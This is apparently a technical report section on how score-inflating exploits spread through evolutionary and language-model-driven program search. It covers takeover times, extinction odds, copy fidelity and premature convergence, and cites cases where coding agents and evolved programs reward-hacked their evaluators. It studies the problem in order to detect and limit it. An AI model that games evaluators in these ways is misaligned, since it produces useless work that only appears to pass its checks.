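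Takeover under this rule is also abrupt. Rudolph calculated the average share of candidates without the exploit during takeover. It is 50 percent for steady-state tournaments of any size. For deletion of the worst member with 1,000 candidates it is 83 percent, so the exploit is rare for most of the 4.1 generations and then fills the population quickly. Because takeover is so rapid, the slides adapted from Eiben and Smith recommend using the rule with large populations or with a ban on duplicates.

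Takeover takes half as long with deletion of the oldest member as with random deletion, even though age has nothing to do with the score. Smith and Vavak explain in *Replacement Strategies in Steady State Genetic Algorithms* that most copies of the best type are recent while it is spreading, so the oldest member usually belongs to another type. They modelled this by assuming that a member's chance of belonging to the best type falls linearly with age. The model matched their simulations closely once they prevented the loss of the best type's last copy. The 7.5 generations in the table come from this approximation, and Smith's later runs finished slightly sooner than it predicts.

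Single runs vary around all these averages. Smith's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 900 replacements, or 0.9 generations, for the steady-state tournament of two in a population of 1,000.

### Population size

Doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the takeover time for tournaments of two from 12.8 to 13.9 generations. The number of copies of the exploit doubles each generation while it is rare, so filling twice as many places takes one more generation, and the ln(ln n) term adds a little more. With a population of a million, takeover takes only 23.7 generations.

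A larger population gives more protection if the user counts evaluations rather than generations. A generation of 2,000 needs twice as many evaluations as a generation of 1,000, so takeover takes about 27,800 evaluations instead of 12,750. The benefit depends on how the user monitors the run. A user who inspects the population every five generations gains almost nothing from the larger size, but one who inspects it every 5,000 evaluations gets more than twice as many inspections before the exploit takes over.

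Takeover time also depends logarithmically on the starting number of copies. If ten copies of the exploit appear at once, perhaps because a language model generates the same trick in several edits, takeover with tournaments of two takes 9.4 generations instead of 12.8.

### What the formula leaves out

Mutation and recombination damage some of the copies, which lowers the growth ratio and can keep the exploit from ever filling the whole population. These operators don't necessarily change how takeover time scales with population size. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses an algorithm that adds one mutated child at a time, on a test problem with two peaks. The descendants of the best candidate, including those that aren't exact copies, still take over in a number of steps proportional to n ln n, unless an equal or better candidate appears on the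 other peak.

The formula also assumes that any candidate can compete with any other. When the population is arranged on a grid or split into islands, an exploit has to spread to its distant parts, so takeover can be much slower.

Working with expected shares leaves out the risk that the first copy disappears. Rudolph, in *On Takeover Times in Spatially Structured Populations*, cites a remark by Thomas Bäck that Goldberg and Deb's calculation implicitly assumes that at least one copy of the best candidate always survives. Generational tournaments do not guarantee this, because every draw in a round may miss a candidate that exists only once. If that happens, the exploit never takes over in that run, so the average takeover time across all runs is infinite.

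## Whether the first exploit survives

Tournaments of two give the empty-list program two copies on average, but each of the 1,000 tournaments has a 0.2 percent chance of drawing it. In 13.5 percent of runs, none of them draws it, and the exploit is gone after one round.

A run in which the best candidate's copies die out has no takeover time, and an average over all runs would mix takeovers with extinctions. Rudolph therefore also calculates the takeover probability, which is the chance that copies of a single best candidate fill the population, and compares the speed of two selection rules only when their takeover probabilities match.

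### Replacement rules that can lose the best candidate

In one of Rudolph's steady-state schemes, the algorithm draws two members at random and replaces a randomly chosen member with a copy of the better one. The best candidate takes over a population of n with probability (n + 1)/(2n), so it disappears in almost half of all runs.

A short calculation gives the same answer. Let q be the chance that a single copy's line eventually dies out. The next change overwrites the copy with probability about 1/3 and adds a second copy with probability about 2/3. If there are two copies, both lines must die out, which has probability q². So q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², and the solution below 1 is q = 1/2.

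If a second tournament picks the candidate to delete, the algorithm can lose a lone best candidate only by drawing it twice in that tournament. The risk is of order 1/n according to Rudolph's bounds, and is about one run in 2,000 for 1,000 candidates.

### What elitism changes

Chance cannot remove a top-scoring exploit under elitism. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* notes that under elitist replacement the best candidates stay in the population even if they never reproduce. Without mutation, the takeover probability is 1.

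Rudolph regarded any rule that can lose the best candidate as questionable in practice. That view assumes that the candidate with the best score is the best solution. In *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024), Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling studied a case where it often isn't. Their score counts the ones in a string of n bits, but a small random fraction of strings gets a bonus of random size. A string with a bonus is an exploit in the sense used here, because the bonus raises its score without adding any ones.

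They compared two algorithms that create λ children from one parent in each generation. The elitist one keeps the best of the parent and its children, while the other always discards the parent and keeps the best child. With exponentially distributed bonuses, the elitist algorithm almost certainly needs a number of evaluations that grows faster than any polynomial in n even to get near the all-ones string. The other algorithm reaches its target score in about n log n evaluations. The elitist algorithm gets stuck on a bonus string, and before it finds a string with enough extra ones to escape, it usually finds one with a slightly larger bonus. The larger bonus makes the next escape harder, and the algorithm typically loses some ones in the move.

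The result depends on how fragile these exploits are. The bonus goes only to one exact string, so a single flipped bit usually destroys it, and if λ is not too large, a generation often contains no intact copy. An exploit that sits in one line of code is much harder to lose. There is also little other theoretical support for discarding the best candidate, and *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) describes the mathematical evidence that it is useful as thin.

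### The early generations as a branching process

Without elitism, whether a new exploit survives depends on its first few generations. While copies are rare, they almost never meet in a tournament, so each one's line survives or dies out independently of the others, which makes this a branching process. With tournaments of size s, each copy leaves s copies on average, and the actual number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many events each have a small chance of happening.

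Let q again be the chance that the line of one copy dies out. If the copy leaves k copies, all k lines have to die out, which has probability q^k. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

q = exp(s(q − 1))

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. If s is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance of dying out.

| Average copies per round | Gone after one round | Dies out eventually |
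|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 42% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Most lines that die out do so in the first generation. With tournaments of two, the chance that the line has died out is 13.5 percent after one generation, 17.7 percent after two and 19.3 percent after three, and it never exceeds 20.3 percent. Once there are five copies, the chance of losing them all is about 0.03 percent. Surviving lines also have slightly more copies than the takeover formula gives, because its average includes extinct lines. After five generations, the survivors have about 40 copies on average, compared with the 32 the formula predicts.

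Population size does not appear in the equation, so a lone exploit is as likely to vanish from a million candidates as from a thousand. The larger population does produce more mutants, however, and therefore more first exploits.

A mutation that happened once can usually happen again, and this matters more than the odds that any single copy survives. If tournaments of two lose 20.3 percent of new exploits, and the search finds the same loophole three separate times, the chance that none of the three takes hold is 0.203³, or 0.8 percent. The chance is the same if three copies appear in the same generation.

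A lone exploit cannot vanish during selection if tournaments draw competitors without replacement, if the algorithm uses universal sampling, or if truncation copies every survivor the same number of times.

Under proportional selection with a roulette wheel, the exploit's margin matters from the start. The empty-list program receives 1.43 copies on average and dies out in 47 percent of runs. If it scored 71 points instead of 100, it would average 1.01 copies and die out in 97 percent of runs.

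### Copy fidelity

The analysis so far has assumed perfect copying. Copy fidelity, p, is the probability that an offspring still carries the exploit after mutation and recombination. On average, the number of offspring that carry a rare exploit is its growth ratio times p, or s × p under tournaments of size s. If this product is 1 or less, the line always dies out eventually, so with tournaments of two the exploit can spread only if p is above one half.

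In *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, Cerf (2014) proved a version of this threshold for large populations, counting only exact copies of the whole bit string. Below the threshold, a single superior string among identical inferior ones almost certainly disappears within a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size. Above it, a new best string spreads to a fixed fraction of the population with a probability that does not shrink as the population grows. The population then keeps this gain for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

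*The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection* (Cerf, 2015) extends the threshold to proportional selection, where the growth ratio is the best score divided by the mean score. With that ratio, the empty-list program would need a fidelity above 70 percent, and an exploit that scores 71 would need almost 99 percent.

Imperfect copying also stops the exploit from filling the population. Under tournaments of two, an exploit with share P has share 2P − P² after selection, and mutation then leaves a fraction p of that:

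P′ = p(2P − P²)

The share settles when P′ = P. Dividing both sides by P gives 1 = p(2 − P), so

settled share = 2 − 1/p

With a fidelity of 0.9, the exploit settles at 89 percent of the population. Truncation at 50 percent starts with the same growth ratio of 2, but once every parent carries the exploit, its share settles at the fidelity p, which is 90 percent here.

| Copy fidelity | Dies out early | Settled share, tournaments of 2 | Settled share, truncation at 50% |
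|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The second column assumes that truncation draws its parents at random from the survivors.)

At a fidelity of 0.9, the 11 percent of programs without the exploit are mostly its damaged offspring, not honest programs. If a broken copy of the exploit scores below the honest programs, a rare honest program wins a tournament of two whenever its opponent lacks the exploit. It therefore gets 2(1 − P) copies on average, where P is the exploit's share of the population. At the settled share of 89 percent, this is 0.22, so the honest lineages die out. They can last only if the exploit's fidelity is below two thirds, and even that assumes that honest programs copy perfectly.

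Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021) use this difference between the rules in *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions* to show how a population can escape a misleading high score. They study problems where the misleading candidates are sparse, so most mutations of such a candidate produce something else. With suitable settings, tournaments of three limit how far those candidates spread, and the remaining candidates keep reproducing until they find the true optimum in polynomial time. Elitist algorithms need exponential time on some of these problems, and so does truncation, which copies every candidate above its cut-off equally often.

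### Why small exploits copy well

Copy fidelity depends mostly on how much of the genome the exploit needs. Suppose mutation flips each of n bits with probability χ/n, so a child differs from its parent in χ bits on average. An exploit that needs k particular bits survives with probability (1 − χ/n)^k, or about exp(−χk/n). In a string of 1,000 bits with one expected flip, fidelity is 37 percent for an exploit that needs every bit, 90 percent for one that needs 100 bits, and 99 percent for one that needs ten.

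With tournaments of two, the first of these declines even when it has the top score, because it multiplies by only 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 per generation. The ten-bit exploit multiplies by 1.98. The empty-list program is like the ten-bit exploit, because once its first line returns an empty list, the lines below never run and mutations there don't affect its score.

Recombination also rarely breaks up compact features. When two parents swap everything after a random cut point, a feature of ten adjacent bits passes whole to one of the two children unless the cut falls inside it, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. Cerf's threshold counts every swap as a loss, so it underestimates the chance that a short exploit survives.

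For a language model's edits, copy fidelity is the share that leave the exploit in place. No such formula exists for this share, so a user would have to calculate it from the run's records.

### The pressure that honest search needs

Work on how much selection pressure non-elitist algorithms need suggests that pressure strong enough for honest solutions is also strong enough for compact exploits. Lehre (2011), in *Fitness-Levels for Non-Elitist Populations*, proved that a non-elitist algorithm makes steady progress if several conditions hold. The main condition is that the growth ratio of the top-ranked candidates, multiplied by the probability that a child scores no lower than its parent, stays above 1. This is the condition for an exploit to spread, with p replaced by the honest solution's fidelity.

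Close to the optimum of a typical test problem, nearly every flipped bit does harm, so the fidelity is about e^(−χ). This gives Lehre's thresholds. Tournament size, β in linear ranking and 1/τ in truncation must each exceed e^χ. Below that value, the algorithm needs exponential time to find the optimum on the problems analyzed. With the standard setting of one expected flip per child, e^χ is 2.72, so tournaments must have at least three members and truncation must keep less than 37 percent of the population. Linear ranking always fails at this setting because β cannot exceed 2.

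An exploit that needs fewer bits than the honest optimum has a higher fidelity, so any tournament size that lets the honest search finish also lets the exploit spread. The reverse does not hold. With tournaments of two and one expected flip, the ten-bit exploit spreads but the population cannot keep a perfect honest solution.

Honest search can still make progress when selection is "too weak". *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Yao, 2010) analyses linear ranking on a problem whose score is the number of ones before the first zero. The population improves until mutation destroys good candidates as fast as selection copies them. For β = 2 and an average of one bit flip per copy, the top-ranked candidates stall when their leading ones cover about 69 percent of the string. Fidelity, the probability that a copy keeps all those ones,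 is then exp(−0.69), or about one half, which reduces the growth ratio from 2 to about 1.

Some designers deliberately work near this limit because more mutation means more exploration. Cerf recommends keeping the product only slightly above 1. *Non-Elitist Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) uses tournaments of eight and sets the expected number of flips to 0.95 times the natural logarithm of eight, or about 1.98. A lone best candidate that needs its whole genome then leaves 1.11 intact copies on average and dies out about 81 percent of the time. An exploit that needs 1 percent of the genome leaves 7.8 and dies out about 0.04 percent of the time. A mutation rate chosen to encourage exploration therefore hinders complicated solutions far more than simple exploits.

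### Noisy scores and drift

Many evaluators score the same candidate differently each time, for example because they test it on random inputs. Branke and Schmidt argue in *Selection in the Presence of Noise* that such noise often acts much like the randomness designers deliberately build into selection.

Rudolph's noisy tournament shows how selection errors affect a lone best candidate. The algorithm draws a few members and normally copies the best over the worst, but with probability ε it copies the worst over the best. In a large population, the probability that the best candidate takes over approaches 1 − ε/(1 − ε), whatever the size of the tournament. At an error rate of 10 percent, the population loses the best candidate in about 11 percent of runs, and at a rate of one third, it loses it in half.

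Noise also makes the size of the lead matter under selection rules that otherwise ignore it. Suppose each score in the sorting example has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. In tournaments of two, an exploit with a true lead of 30 points beats an honest program 86 percent of the time, leaves 1.7 copies on average and dies out in 30 percent of runs. With a lead of one point, it wins 51 percent of the time and dies out in 95 percent of runs.

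When all candidates have the same score, their shares of the population change only through random sampling, which is called genetic drift. Gulayeva and colleagues call the takeover time in their equal-score experiments the noise takeover time. With roulette-wheel sampling it averaged 205 generations for 100 candidates, 394 for 200 and 818 for 400, or about two generations per candidate. Tournament size made no difference with ordinary random draws. When competitors entered without replacement, larger tournaments shortened the noise takeover time, from 396 generations at size two to 254 at size four in a population of 100. Under proportional selection with universal sampling there was no drift, and every run reached the limit of 100,000 generations without the population becoming uniform.

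When an exploit and an honest solution have the same score, drift decides which one takes over. If a perfect sorting program, which also scores 100, appears after the exploit has filled the other 999 places, selection does not favour it, and its chance of taking over is one in a thousand. With ordinary tournaments, it disappears in the first round 37 percent of the time. Its actual chance of taking over is lower still, because it is copied less faithfully than the exploit.

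## Premature convergence and the loss of alternatives

Evolving populations tend to become uniform, whether or not they have found a good solution. *An Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) defines convergence as the progression towards uniformity and repeats De Jong's 1975 criterion. A gene, or position in the genome, has converged when 95 percent of the population share the same value for it, and the population has converged when all its genes have.

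Every successful run ends in convergence, so convergence is a fault only when it comes too early. Premature convergence happens when genes from a few candidates, better than the others at the time but not optimal, spread through the population. The population then settles on a local maximum, a solution that beats its near neighbours but is not the best available.

Takeover makes all the genes converge together. With tournaments of two and perfect copying, the empty-list program makes up more than 95 percent of the population by generation 12. Drift can also cause convergence. It needs no difference in score but is usually much slower, so the speed of convergence is a fair clue to its cause.

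De Jong's criterion, which counts a gene as converged once 95 percent of the population shares the same value, can miss a takeover. With tournaments of two and a copy fidelity of 0.9, the exploit settles at 89 percent and never meets the criterion, although the honest lineages have died out. Copy fidelity has to be above about 95 percent for the exploit's gene to count as converged. A count of distinct programs can also mislead, because harmless mutations pile up below the empty-list program's first line and make the population look varied.

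In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to see past such surface variety by grouping candidates by design idea. They then compute the effective number of ideas, weighting each by its frequency. If 49 of 50 molecules share one scaffold and the last has another, the effective number is about 1.1 rather than 2. They diagnose harmful narrowing when three conditions hold together: few effective ideas, a long plateau with at least 30 percent of the budget unused, and a substantial gap to a reference solution that somebody has already reached.

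They applied this test to 161 runs in which language models designed molecules, chose nodes to monitor in a network, or wrote code for graphics processors. All three conditions held in 55.3 percent of the runs, and 78.3 percent showed at least some support for harmful narrowing. The thresholds are working values chosen for each task, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall picture.

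### What spreads with the winner

Selection copies whole candidates, so a winner's irrelevant or slightly harmful features spread along with the ones that raised its score. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, measured this "hitch-hiking" in a model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each of 1,000 candidates has 20 genes, and each gene is correct, incorrect or undecided. A candidate guesses its undecided genes afresh in each of up to 1,000 trials, and it can succeed only if none of its genes is incorrect. Its score ranges from 1 to 20 and is higher the sooner it gets all 20 genes right.

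Almost every candidate scores 1 at first. Around generations 5 to 15, a few appear that score nearly 20 times as much. Harvey marked the genes of the first of these and traced them as recombination mixed them with others in later generations. Within ten generations, half or more of all the genes in the population typically came from that one candidate.

The winning candidate's undecided genes spread with it. Selection against them was very weak, because a candidate with one undecided gene has an expected score of 19.96 instead of 20. Drift then determined which of them stayed. In 19 of 20 runs, at least one gene was undecided in every member of the population after 500 generations, and on average about 11 percent of all genes were still undecided. Earlier researchers had thought the curve for undecided genes was slowly approaching zero. Harvey also narrowed the range of scores to between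 1 and 2, which delayed the sweep to about generation 50 but left it similarly sharp.

In the sorting example, the main thing copied along with the loophole is the parent's sorting code. Before the takeover, the 999 programs without the loophole may sort in different ways. One might handle short lists well while another reliably moves the largest numbers to the end, and recombination could have joined the two. After the takeover, only one parent's attempt at sorting is left, and a line above it stops it from running.

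Selection no longer protects that code. Suppose it occupies half of a 1,000-bit program and mutation flips one bit per copy on average. A child then inherits it undamaged 61 percent of the time, and after ten generations fewer than 1 percent of lineages still have it intact. Recombination cannot repair the damage efficiently, because crossing two nearly identical programs produces little that is new. Only mutation can still introduce much variation, and Beasley and colleagues describe this as a slow, random search.

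### Losing one of two peaks

In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, Corus and colleagues studied how early the alternatives can disappear. Their main test function, TwoMax, scores a string of n bits by the distance between its number of ones and n/2. The all-ones and all-zeros strings are therefore two equally high peaks, each scoring n/2. At each step, the algorithm adds one mutated child and deletes the worst member of the population. A run succeeds if it finds both peaks.

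They proved that even picking parents at random, with no preference for high scores, puts too much pressure on the population to keep both sides. For long strings and any population size polynomial in n, the whole population almost certainly ends up on one side of the middle soon after the start. One of the random starting strings usually lies clearly further from the middle than the others, and its descendants fill the population before the other lines can catch up. By then the population is so far from the middle that mutating back to the other side takes exponential time.

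The takeover starts from a poor candidate. With 200 bits and 1,000 random strings, the best starting string scores only about 24 of a possible 100 points, and its lead doesn't indicate which side has the better peak. Corus and colleagues showed this with a variant in which one slope stops short, at a lower peak. If that peak isn't too close to the middle, a population whose parents are chosen at random ends up entirely on the side with the lower peak in about half of all runs.

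The experiments compared several ways of picking the parent, with 1,000 runs for each setting. On 200-bit strings, ordinary tournaments found both peaks less often than random selection, while inverse tournaments, in which the worst entrant becomes the parent, found both more often. Always breeding from the worst member of the population also worked well. With mutations that flip exactly one bit, this method needed about n^1.5 candidates for n-bit strings (1,000 for 100 bits) to find both peaks with high probability, while random selection needed far more.

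The weakest selection pressure was not best in every case. In the variant with 200 bits and a lower peak of 80 points, always breeding from the worst member found both peaks in at most half of the runs, because the algorithm kept choosing candidates stuck on the lower peak. Inverse tournaments overcame this problem, and Corus and colleagues recommend using small ones.

Lower selection pressure slows the search. On 1,000 logic puzzles with 100 variables, each attempted 100 times, random parents produced the first solutions soonest, but breeding from the worst member solved more puzzles by the end. Independent searches with one candidate each solved even more, so the shared population was a handicap on those puzzles. On packing problems, inverse tournaments of ten, which choose the worst of ten candidates as a parent, tended to beat the independent searches.

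### Variety that mutation does not supply

On TwoMax, mutation can produce any string and selection discards the alternatives, but a language model may not produce the alternatives at all. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this without scoring or selection, so neither a high score nor competition between candidates could narrow the search. They gave a model a program in a small language for steering an agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version. Over 300 steps, they accepted every valid answer and fed it back in.

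The main experiment ran each of 50 prompts from three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. The prompts differed only in the wording of the instruction. Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", in which placeholders replace the actions, directions and conditions, so two programs that differ only in turning left or right share a skeleton. For comparison, they ran 150 chains with the classical mutation of genetic programming, which replaces a random part of the program with random code.

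| Mutation | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct skeletons in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Classical random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Language model, most exploratory prompt | 269 | 140 |
| Language model, prompt asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Language model, prompt asking for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

(The figures for the language model are averages over 30 repeated chains from one starting program.)

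The median chain visited about ten skeletons, and 87 percent of the 150 chains visited fewer than 20. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. The wording of the prompt had a very large and unpredictable effect, and prompts that looked alike could produce very different results.

Narrowing also varied by model, and was generally worse in smaller models and in those without reasoning. Gurkan and colleagues ran seven models with four prompts each. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 produced six distinct programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 301 programs and 225 skeletons. There was only one chain per combination, so the evidence for ranking the models is weak.

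Selection is therefore not the only cause of uniformity in a population of language-model programs. If a given model and prompt produce only ten structures in 300 unselected steps, finding ten structures in an evolved population is not evidence of a takeover. It is better to compare the population with an unselected chain from the same model and prompt. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running such chains before a search to find prompts that keep producing new structures.

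This carries over only partly to an evolving population. A chain is a single line of descent, while a population holds many, which may settle on different structures. The experiments used one small language, and programs with the same skeleton can behave differently. Selection might also push a search out of the structures that the model keeps returning to, a question Gurkan and colleagues leave open.

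The narrowing probably helps an exploit both spread and persist. A model that mostly swaps details inside a fixed structure will usually preserve an exploit that lies in the structure, which raises the exploit's copy fidelity. It will also be slow to rebuild an honest program after a takeover. A model that rewrites the whole program, by contrast, could produce a complete sorting routine in one step, which random bit flips would practically never do.

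### Stuck at a low score, or wrong at a high one

The condition of a uniform population can vary greatly depending on which program filled it. The table shows three populations of 1,000 programs in the sorting example. The last column gives the expected number of copies that one new honest program scoring 72 would receive under tournaments of two.

| Every member is a copy of | Mean score | Sorts lists | Copies of a new 72-point program |
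|---|---|---|---|
| A half-working sorting program | 70 | Partly | 2 |
| The empty-list program | 100 | No | 0.001 |
| A perfect sorting program | 100 | Yes | 0.001 |

All three populations have converged by De Jong's criterion. The first has converged prematurely, which is evident from its low score. Useful mutations may be rare there, but selection favours any that occur. In the second population, selection works against every partial repair. A mutation that deletes the offending first line restores, at best, a program that scores about 70 and almost certainly leaves no offspring. The algorithm records nothing that distinguishes the second population from the third.

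The diagnostic test of Ran and colleagues has the same limitation, since it requires a gap between the run's best score and that of a reference solution. If an exploit matches or beats the reference, there is no gap, and the test returns "collapse not established" because the run may have found a competitive solution. That reasoning is sensible for premature convergence, but a score-based test of this kind would not flag the empty-list population.

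*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) used language models to evolve algorithms for cosmology. One task was to reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from its present distribution. The evaluator measured the correlation between each reconstruction and the known starting point of a simulation, averaged with equal weight on all length scales, although the science depends mainly on the large ones. Evolution found algorithms that scored well but were scientifically useless, because they gave up much of their accuracy at large scales for marginal gains at small ones.

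Suppose, to illustrate the loophole, that the average covers 50 bands, ten of them at large scales. An algorithm that loses 0.20 of correlation in each of those ten and gains 0.06 in each of the other 40 raises its average by 0.008, so rank-based selection favors it. Li and colleagues added penalties to enforce a minimum correlation at large scales, and report that this effectively eliminated the problem.

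Their other failure was ordinary premature convergence. When selection put too much weight on the current best programs, the population kept refining minor variations of a mediocre solution. MadEvolve splits its population into five islands, and by default each sends the best tenth of its programs to a neighbour every five generations. It also keeps an archive of programs that differ in length and structure. Even so, in several early runs all the islands converged to nearly identical programs. Li and colleagues responded by adjusting the migration settings, the balance between trying different language models and relying on the most successful one, and the mix of small edits and full rewrites. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to spot the problem. This is an engineering account, not a controlled experiment, but it describes adjustments to the search that were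 separate from the penalties added to the evaluator.

More exploration does not change how the evaluator ranks candidates. If the averaged correlation rewards a useless algorithm, it does so on every island, and a search that tries more kinds of program has more chances to find the loophole. Even with a corrected evaluator, a population can still settle too early on a mediocre but legitimate solution. The usual remedies for premature convergence are unreliable. Ran and colleagues tried higher sampling temperatures, several models at once and web search in 65 molecule-design runs, and 53.8 percent of the runs still met all three conditions for harmful narrowing.

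Remedies for premature convergence can greatly delay the spread of an exploit. A steady-state algorithm that deletes the worst of 1,000 members has a takeover time of 7.5 generations with random parents. If the parent is instead the loser of a tournament of two, a copy of the exploit reproduces only when both entrants carry it, and the same calculation gives about 1,640 generations. The exploit still has the top score, so the delay helps only if legitimate programs reach that score or someone notices the exploit.

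A late correction is also easier while alternatives survive. In the sorting example with generational tournaments of two, honest programs still make up about 77 percent of the population in generation 8. If the programmer makes the evaluator reject empty lists at that point, the search continues from a score of 70 with most of its variety. By generation 13 the expected number of honest programs is below one, and a search corrected then has to restart from whatever is left of the sorting code that the winner carried.

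## Whether a loophole, once found, dominates every later generation

Researchers often treat the spread of a loophole as a foregone conclusion. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that if one hack with an inflated score dominates parent selection, degenerate strategies spread through the population and further search becomes effectively meaningless. The claim rests on six premises:

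1. The exploit scores higher than every honest solution.
2. Selection depends only on the score.
3. Offspring inherit the exploit.
4. No honest lineage overtakes the exploit later.
5. The evaluator stays the same.
6. The population mixes freely, so any candidate can compete with any other.

The conclusion is that almost all later candidates carry the exploit.

If all six premises hold and chance doesn't remove the first copies, the loophole comes to dominate the population, within about 13 generations for 1,000 programs and tournaments of two. The empty-list program fits the premises unusually well, but other exploits often don't. Changing the sorting example one detail at a time shows what happens when a premise fails.

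### An honest program with the same score

Exploits can score far higher than honest programs because they skip the part of the task that limits honest programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by placing 3 of 300 transactions. On CloudCast, a task about planning data transfers, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that genuine programs reached at most about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015. The researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

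The gap disappears when the score has a maximum that honest programs can reach. Suppose a perfect sorting program appears in the same generation as the empty-list program, and both survive. Each doubles its copies while it is rare, so each ends up with about half of the population. Selection then favors neither, and their shares change only by drift. By the standard formula, drift takes about 1,400 generations on average to eliminate one of them, and each is equally likely to remain. If the sorting program appears three generations later, the empty-list program already has eight copies, and the sorting program's chance of displacing it falls to one in nine.

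These odds assume that both programs copy equally well. If 99 percent of the exploit's offspring keep the trick but only 90 percent of the sorting program's offspring still sort perfectly, the ratio of sorting programs to exploits falls by about 9 percent per generation. Starting from equal shares, the sorting program falls below 1 percent after about 48 generations. Over a long run with equal scores, the program that is harder to break tends to spread, and that is usually the exploit.

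### Selection that uses more than the score

Some algorithms penalise common candidates. Suppose the algorithm deducts from each program's score 60 points times the share of the population that produces exactly the same output. The programs that don't exploit the loophole all sort badly in different ways, so they lose almost nothing. The empty-list program scores close to 100 while it is rare and 70 once it fills half of the population.

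Under proportional selection, the exploit's share settles near one half. Tournaments of two select the fitter program regardless of the size of its lead, so the exploit wins every tournament against an honest program when its share is just below one half and loses every one when it is just above. The share therefore swings between about 25 and 75 percent for as long as the run lasts.

Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, proposed a selection rule with a similar effect. It draws a score at random between the lowest and the highest in the population and copies the candidate nearest to it, which favours sparsely populated score levels. If the only scores are 70 and 100, half of all draws land nearer to 100, so the empty-list program would jump from one copy to about 500 in a single round and then stay there. The rule stops the takeover, but it gives the exploit the fastest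 start of any rule discussed so far.

### Exploits that mutation breaks

Low copy fidelity can let an exploit persist without dominating. With tournaments of two and a fidelity of 60 percent, an exploit with the top score settles at a third of the population.

### One lineage or one loophole

"Dominance" can refer to a lineage, meaning the descendants of the first exploit, or to the loophole, meaning every candidate that uses the flaw. A loophole can dominate even if no single lineage does.

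Suppose the sorting evaluator also deducts one point per line of code. The first empty-list program still has eleven lines of unused sorting code below its first line, so it scores 88. A program from a different honest parent then returns an empty list in a single line and scores 99. This second exploit replaces the first as fast as the first replaced the honest programs. After a dozen or so generations the first lineage is gone, but still none of the programs can sort.

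Several lineages can also share the population if mutation keeps finding the same loophole. Suppose one new empty-list program appears in each generation and all of them survive. Under tournaments of two, every lineage doubles each generation while exploits are rare, so the oldest ends up with about half of the exploiting programs, the next with a quarter, and so on. A user who deletes the entire oldest lineage therefore removes only about half of the exploiting programs.

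The same loophole can be discovered more than once. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes runs that evolved rules for discarding part of a language model's working memory. In one long run, a program that did not use the loophole led at iteration 1073, but by iteration 1264 a program from another lineage had displaced it by discarding nothing. Two earlier runs had independently dropped the same piece of code, with the same result.

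An honest lineage can also overtake an exploit, but only if a score higher than the exploit's is possible. Longer searches don't reliably favour honest lineages. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked reward hacking by coding agents at each step of a search and found that it persisted as the search continued, with the most severe cases often growing worse. Longer searches gave the agents more chances both to improve genuine programs and to find new exploits.

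### Evaluators that change and populations that do not mix

Users usually repair a faulty evaluator once they notice the fault. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, one of the mathematicians found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. The study also includes the remark that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". An AI critic checked the experiments for common loopholes before the runs started, but new ones still appeared during them. A takeover may therefore end when a user repairs the evaluator, though the repair helps most if some honest lineages are still alive.

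Many systems deliberately restrict mixing. If 1,000 programs are split evenly among five islands that never exchange members, an exploit that arises once can spread to at most a fifth of the population. Most island systems do exchange members, so the separation only delays the spread. The memory-discarding run above had 12 islands, and the exploit still became the best program overall.

Even a strong takeover can leave many candidates without the exploit. In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, but only a little over a third of all candidates had its score. A language model keeps proposing broken or unrelated programs whatever the archive contains. So the exploit does not spread to almost all later candidates in such a run, although here it filled every place that affected the result.

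### Whether stronger selection changes the outcome or only the speed

When all six premises hold, selection strength changes only how fast the loophole takes over. Takeover takes 4.5 generations with tournaments of seven and 12.8 with tournaments of two, and both leave the same population of empty-list programs.

Selection strength affects the outcome only when copying is imperfect. A rare exploit spreads only if its growth ratio times its copy fidelity exceeds 1, so stronger selection allows less reliably copied exploits to spread. Goldberg and Deb applied this calculation to useful gene combinations in Genitor. With a growth ratio of about 7.4, a combination can lose 86.5 percent of its copies to mutation and recombination without becoming rarer. An exploit that survives in only 30 percent of its offspring dies out under tournaments of two or three, but can settle at a little over a quarter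 of the population under tournaments of seven.

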